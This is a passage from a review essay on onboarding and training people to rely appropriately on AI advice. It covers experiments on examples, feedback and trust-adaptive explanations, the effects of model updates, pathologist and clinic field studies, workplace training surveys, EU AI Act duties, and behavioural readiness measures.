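Participants who saw the examples improved by 0.63 pictures out of eight between the tests, while those who saw only the advice got slightly worse (−0.19). The difference was significant (p = 0.04). Relative self-reliance was 74.6% with examples and 64.9% without, and relative AI reliance was 66.0% with examples and 57.8% without. Both were higher with examples, as hoped, but neither difference was significant.

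A statistical model of the results linked learning to higher relative self-reliance, but the simple correlation was only 0.18 (p = 0.07), so the evidence for this link is weaker than it appears from the model. People who learned more may also have been more attentive, which would help them reject wrong advice regardless of what they had learned. Learning had no overall link with relative AI reliance, so getting better at recognising birds did not make people more willing to accept a correction.

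Still, the experiment suggests that when outcomes arrive late or never, users could benefit from comparing a new case with old ones whose answers are already known. Users who saw only the AI's advice learned nothing about the birds from it.

### Help that adapts during use

Unlike outcome feedback, a prompt is meant to change how users think about the current case without telling them the answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tested such prompts in addition to feedback, and chose them according to how much the user trusted the AI. Users saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer when their trust was low, and a counter-explanation with reasons the answer might be wrong when their trust was high.

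The participants were doctors and laypeople who answered school science questions. Adapting the explanations to users' trust cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. These are the best results from several versions of the experiment, and the groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople per condition. Forced pauses at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance, but pauses at moments of low trust did not reduce under-reliance. Someone inclined to reject the AI's advice may use the extra time to confirm her own view.

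Unlike the coloured light in the Lahore group's trial of a nudge for physicians, which depended on the advice, trust-adaptive help depends on the user's trust. An AI that is right 71% of the time will usually also be right when trust is high, so most counter-explanations will be objections to correct advice. Users benefit only if they can tell a sound objection from a weak one. The method also requires them to rate their trust after every case, which few workplaces would tolerate. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but their estimates were not accurate enough.

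Ma and colleagues (2024), in *"Are You Really Sure?"*, tried to correct users' confidence in themselves. Their methods included prompting users to consider why the opposite answer might be right and giving them feedback on how well their confidence had matched their results. Calibrating self-confidence improved the joint performance of people and AI and made reliance more rational in some respects. The logical reasoning tutorial by He and colleagues had the same aim, but it came before the final set of questions, so it could not adapt to changes in users' confidence as they worked.

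### When the model changes

Users can do worse after an update to a model that is more accurate overall if it makes new errors in cases where they had learned to trust the old one. Bansal and colleagues cite their own earlier work in which this happened. They call an update backward compatible if the new model is still right in the cases where the old one was right.

Suppose a user has learned that a model is always wrong on one type of case, which makes up 20 of every 100 cases, and always right on the rest. She ignores its advice on that type and gets 70% of those cases right on her own. The supplier then replaces the model with a more accurate one, but she still ignores its advice on those cases.

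| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| AI right outside the old error region (80 cases) | 80 | 72 |
| AI right inside the old error region (20 cases) | 0 | 18 |
| AI right in total | 80 | 90 |
| User right in total if she follows the lesson | 94 | 86 |

The new model gets ten more cases right than the old one, but the user gets eight fewer right. She now accepts eight new errors and ignores good advice in the region where the old model made errors, although her own answers there are worse than the new model's. If she accepted all of the new model's answers, she would get 90 cases right.

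After an AI model is updated, feedback could gradually correct what a user learned in training about its errors, provided the feedback covers the AI's answers as well as her own. If she learns only whether her own decisions were right, she will eventually notice the AI's new errors, but she won't find out that it has improved in the cases where she ignores it. Developers could also test each new model on the training cases before release, and withdraw or rewrite any lesson that no longer holds. This would reveal which old errors have disappeared, but finding new ones requires testing a wider range of cases.

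### An experiment to compare them

None of the experiments in this section randomly varied both a lesson on an error region and outcome feedback, so comparisons between the two rest on separate studies with different tasks. Half of the people who took Mozannar and colleagues' nine lessons on Wikipedia topics could describe where the AI failed, while one of Marvin's players needed dozens of rounds to learn a simpler region. This does little to show that lessons work faster, because a task with questions about passages has very little in common with one that uses coloured shapes.

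A fair comparison would need four groups that work through the same cases with the same AI. One would get a lesson, one outcome feedback, one both and one neither. People without the lesson would spend the same time on an unrelated text. The AI should have two error regions, a rare one that the lesson covers and a common one that the lesson omits. If lessons and feedback both work as intended, people with the lesson will catch the rare errors, people with feedback will catch the common ones, and only people with both will catch all of them.

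After about 100 cases, everyone would take a test without feedback, with enough cases from both regions to measure over-reliance and under-reliance in each. Some test cases should come without AI, to show whether people had learned about the AI or had just become better at the task. The researchers could then switch to a new model, restore feedback for those who had it before, and measure how long each group took to adjust.

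If people varied as much as the Estonian students did in the trial of a short text about ChatGPT, the experiment would need about 250 participants in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect of either the lesson or the feedback on over-reliance. It would need about 1,000 to have the same chance of detecting whether the lesson makes feedback ten points more or less effective.

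## Interviews, workplace surveys and legal duties to train users

Interviews are useful evidence of what users want to know about an AI, surveys of what training employers provide, and statutes of what training the law requires. But the information users want may not help them rely on the AI appropriately, and training that is provided or required may not work. Only a comparison of trained and untrained users can show whether training has an effect.

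### What pathologists asked for

The best-known interviews on onboarding are in *Hello AI* (2019), for which a Google team led by Carrie Cai interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions for prostate cancer diagnosis. Besides the reasons behind each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know in advance what the AI was like in general. They compared this to what they know about a colleague whose second opinion they seek, such as the colleague's standards and how well those match their own.

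In a later case study, *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) sorted these requests into four kinds.

- Capabilities and limitations: how well does the AI do overall, and how well on the cases that people find difficult?
- Functionality: what information does it use, and does that include the patient's history?
- Medical point of view: who labelled the cases it learned from, and does it tend to grade cancers too severely or too leniently?
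- Design objective: what did its developers optimise it for, such as missing few cancers or raising few false alarms?

The human-AI card in the traffic-light study drew on these interviews. Some of the answers could help a user tell right advice from wrong. For example, if an AI tends to assign grades that are too high, a high grade deserves more doubt than a low one. Other answers, such as who labelled the training data, can't help with this because they are the same for every case, as an average accuracy figure is.

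The interviews don't show which answers would improve decisions, and people can be poor judges of what helps them. In the hotel-review tutorials, participants rated random examples as less useful than written guidelines, even though the examples helped at least as much. The samples are also small. For example, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, interviewed 12 health professionals and four students about how to introduce AI to people without a technical background.

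### Turning the requests into training material

Cai and colleagues then wrote a slide deck for pathologists who were about to grade prostate biopsies with an AI assistant, but couldn't answer many of the pathologists' questions. Pathologists wanted to know how the AI handled particular subtypes and damaged tissue, but nobody had labelled the data that way. Different engineers knew about different odd mistakes the AI made. For example, it might mark one half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, which no pathologist would do.

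The team also found that standard accuracy measures, even with graphs, didn't help pathologists decide when to follow the AI. Pathologists started from their own first impression. For example, if they thought a case was grade group 2, they wanted to know how likely they were to be grading too high, and how likely the AI was to do so. (Higher grade groups mean more severe cancer.) In the analysis, the AI was particularly good at separating group 1 from group 2, so the slides advised pathologists who were unsure between the two to consider the AI's suggestion carefully if it was group 1.

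This is more useful than an average. Suppose a pathologist leans towards group 2 on 100 biopsies that the AI puts in group 1, and 65 of them belong in group 1 and 35 in group 2. Following the AI would give her 65 right answers instead of 35. She couldn't work this out from her overall accuracy and the AI's. Readers of the traffic-light card had to do that kind of calculation themselves, whereas Cai and colleagues did it for their readers.

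Twenty pathologists read the slides and then graded biopsies with and without the AI. They received a short summary of the slides every week of the eight-week study. Seventeen completed a survey at the end, and many named the advice on groups 1 and 2 as the most valuable part. Despite the weekly summaries, only nine of the 17 mentioned this advice when the researchers asked what they remembered.

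| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nine pathologists who recalled the advice | 71% | 78% |
| Eight who did not | 69% | 72% |

The pathologists who recalled the advice were significantly more accurate than the others when using the AI (p = 0.003), but the two groups did not differ detectably without it (p = 0.48). This would be expected if the advice helped, but Cai and colleagues warn that it doesn't establish causation. They made the comparison after seeing the results, and they asked about the advice only at the end, so some pathologists may have remembered it because the AI had already helped them with such cases. More careful pathologists may also have paid more attention to both the slides and the AI. Cai and colleagues don't report a test of whether the first group's gain of seven points was larger than the second group's gain of three. All 20 pathologists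 had read the slides, so the study can't show how they would have done without them.

Two survey comments also suggest that pathologists became more willing to accept the AI's advice in general, rather than better at telling good advice from bad. One pathologist said they might have ignored the AI more often had they not known how well it agreed with subspecialists, and another said they would have trusted its grades less without the slides.

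The slides had a clearer effect on the developers. Pathologists were more worried about missed tumours than false alarms, because they would probably notice a false alarm when they looked at the tissue. The team adjusted the model to miss fewer tumours and collected more examples of the cases that pathologists found tricky. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest drafting onboarding material early, while developers can still change the system.

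### Learning a tool on the job

Field studies show problems that training cannot fully prepare users for. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics in Thailand, where a Google system screened eye photographs for damage caused by diabetes. The system did not assess photographs below a certain quality, which were common in the clinics. MIT Technology Review reported that it rejected more than a fifth of all photographs, partly because nurses were working quickly in poor light. Some nurses tried retaking or editing rejected photographs, often without success.

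When the system refuses to assess a photograph, the user gets no advice, so the refusal can't be classed as right or wrong advice. Patients still had to visit a specialist on another day, sometimes when the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. A lesson on the kinds of cases the system gets wrong would not have prepared the nurses for this. Seeing a few rejected photographs and getting some instructions on lighting might have, though better lamps could have helped more.

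Beede and colleagues report that most nurses were comfortable judging whether an eye showed signs of the disease but didn't know how to grade its severity. Several also hoped that the AI's answers would improve their own assessments. Learning from the AI could work well if it is accurate, but a nurse who learns to grade from the AI alone will also pick up its mistakes and then be less able to catch them.

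Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had used their system for much longer. The county introduced the screening tool in 2016. For each report of possible abuse or neglect, it gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later enter foster care. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours at the agency and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors.

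How much the workers relied on the score depended on what they knew about a case beyond the model's inputs, how they thought the model's abilities compared with their own, pressure from the organisation, and their awareness that the model predicted something other than what they had to decide. The later critical-use experiment was designed to teach novices to apply knowledge of a case that the model lacked. Training could also correct mistaken beliefs about the model and explain what it predicts.

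Organisational pressure can lead users to follow a score they know is misleading, and more training wouldn't fix this. If the score was 18 or higher, a supervisor who wanted to close the report without an investigation had to go through an override process, while accepting the score required no extra step. A supervisor might therefore recognise a misleading score and still let the investigation go ahead. A researcher who looked only at the decision would count this as a failure of judgement.

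Kawakami and colleagues also cite a statistical analysis of past decisions by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which found encouraging signs that the county's workers, taken together, compensated for erroneous scores. The analysis doesn't show whether they learned to do so from a course, from colleagues or from years of taking calls.

### How much training workers get

Many workers who use AI have had little or no training, although the surveys are hard to compare. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 2,000 UK workers for O'Reilly, which sells training. Cawley (2026) reports in *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* that 35% had received no training and only 16% had received training related to their role. The survey also found that 24% verified the AI's answers and 39% had acted on answers that were inaccurate or unsuitable.

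O'Reilly sells training, so it has an obvious interest in reporting a shortage of it. The figures may still be accurate, but they don't fully support the headline, which blames training and trust. The survey would need to show at least that workers with training verified more answers than workers without it, and these totals don't show that.

Verification is also an imperfect goal. Checking every AI-written meeting invitation wastes time, and a worker who checks only the figures in a contract may be relying on the AI sensibly.

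Surveys by organisations that don't mainly sell courses have similar findings, though few of them are disinterested. The consultancy EY found that 23% of UK respondents had received significant workplace training or education on AI, according to ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK*. EY's head of AI for the UK and Ireland told ITPro that training makes users better at spotting errors, but the 23% figure is not evidence of that.

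The job site Indeed surveyed more than 80,000 workers in eight countries. FE News' *UK among global leaders on workplace AI use* reports that people who used AI were more likely than non-users to say they were undertrained, and that over half of AI users in Japan and France said they lacked adequate training. Indeed attributes this to people discovering how much they don't know once they start using AI. If so, feeling undertrained is a poor measure of how much training someone has had, and a good course might even make people feel more undertrained.

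YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* found that, among those who use AI at work, 71% use tools that their employer neither requires nor prohibits, 25% use tools that their employer requires, and 11% use tools that their employer has banned or would disapprove of. (Some workers use more than one kind.) This suggests a practical obstacle to training, because an employer can hardly teach people where a particular system fails if it doesn't know they are using it. It can then offer only general lessons, which have the weakest record in experiments.

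### Why literacy surveys can't show what training does

Other studies compare people who already know a lot about AI with people who don't. Jacobs and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, gave clinicians recommendations for treating depression, and clinicians less familiar with machine learning were more likely to follow them. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found a less regular pattern among 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

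A third study, from Aalto University in Finland, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, found that people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. In the first experiment, 246 people used AI to solve 20 logical-reasoning problems from the LSAT. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. A second experiment with 452 people replicated the findings.

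Researchers in the first and third studies didn't assign people to be more or less AI-literate, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The first study therefore doesn't show that lessons reduce over-reliance, and the third doesn't show that they make people overconfident. Suppose that specialists accept 20% of wrong advice and generalists accept 60%, however much they know about AI. If 70% of the AI-literate doctors are specialists, compared with 30% of the others, the literate group will accept 32% of the wrong advice and the others 48%. Literacy would appear to prevent a third of the errors, even though it had no effect.

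The Aalto result has another problem if literacy scores depend on people's own ratings. The university's account refers to users who "considered themselves more AI literate". Someone who tends to overrate herself will probably overrate both her knowledge of AI and her test score, and this alone could produce the correlation. The outcome is also different from reliance, since a person can overestimate her score and still have been right to follow the AI on most questions.

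Even if AI literacy does affect reliance, training might not have the same effect. Engineers and researchers learn about AI over years, partly by seeing systems fail, and a two-hour course can't reproduce that. The pattern Horowitz and Kahn found raises the possibility that a short lesson could make cautious beginners overconfident. Only an experiment that randomly assigns the lesson could establish whether it does.

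### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) directly concern onboarding. They impose duties on providers, which develop AI systems or market them under their own name, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, which include many systems for assessing job applicants or people's creditworthiness. The table gives the duties as the EU adopted them in 2024.

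| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures to ensure, as far as they can, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A system that allows the people overseeing it to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output |
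| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Human oversight by people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and the support they need |

Article 4 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 February 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing companies' direct obligation under the article with a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage AI literacy. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in revised form on 27 July 2026, so employers should check the current consolidated text of Article 4 before relying on the 2024 wording.

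The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028.

None of the three articles, as adopted, requires an organisation to show that training changed what its staff accept or reject. They set no measure of reliance and no minimum score, so an organisation could point to a course, an attendance list and a set of instructions as evidence of compliance. One could argue that the wording implies such a requirement. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and someone who accepts most of its wrong advice is hardly doing so. "Competence" in Article 26 could also mean proven skill.

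Awareness of automation bias is an especially weak standard. The simulator students who had only been warned about failures could plausibly have passed a test of that awareness, as could the trained physicians in Lahore, but neither group coped well when the AI failed.

Training can't solve the problem of a supervisor who recognises bad advice but finds it difficult to overrule. The word "authority" in Article 26 addresses this problem, so it may matter more than it seems to.

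### Measuring readiness from records of use

In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026) proposes judging onboarding by behaviour instead. Organisations would use records of what users did with an AI's advice to measure whether the people and the AI are ready to work together. Lee groups the measures into four families: the quality of final decisions, how people used the advice, the harm that resulted, and what users learned over time.

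These hypothetical records show how some of the measures work. For each of 100 cases, a user answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | 58 |
| User wrong, AI right | 22 | 14 |
| User right, AI wrong | 12 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 82 |

The user was right 70 times alone, the AI 80 times, and the two together 82 times. The "team gain" is 12 decisions over the user alone and two over the AI alone. Someone who always chose the better of the two answers would have been right 92 times, so the avoidable loss, which Lee calls regret, is ten decisions. Eight of those came from rejecting the AI's correction and two from abandoning a right answer, a breakdown that certificates of attendance don't record. This user needs help accepting good advice, and another general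 warning about AI errors would probably make matters worse.

Lee also proposes measuring how strongly acceptance depends on whether the AI is right, which is close to discrimination. An organisation that calculated this by subtracting the acceptance rate for wrong advice from the rate for right advice could mistake the effect of a general warning for progress. In the first worked example, the warning widened that gap from 30 percentage points to 40 without improving discrimination.

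Measuring appropriate reliance needs more detailed records than those the AI Act mentions. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. These logs need not include the user's initial answer, given before seeing the AI's advice, and the correct answer often becomes known late or never. Organisations could address both problems by mixing old cases with known outcomes into the normal workload and asking users to answer those cases first without the AI.

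Certifying individual users would take a long time. If an AI is right 90% of the time, 200 decisions contain only about 20 pieces of wrong advice. If a user accepted half of those, the 95% confidence interval for their over-reliance rate would be roughly 28% to 72%. Pooling 20 such users would narrow the interval to about 45% to 55% at best, which is precise enough to evaluate a course but doesn't show how much any one user over-relies on the AI.

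Lee doesn't say when a user counts as "AI-ready", so the framework doesn't yet give regulators a pass mark. Better scores after a course wouldn't prove that the course caused them either, because users also learn on the job. Testing a random half of the staff before the course and the rest after it would separate the course's effect from learning on the job.
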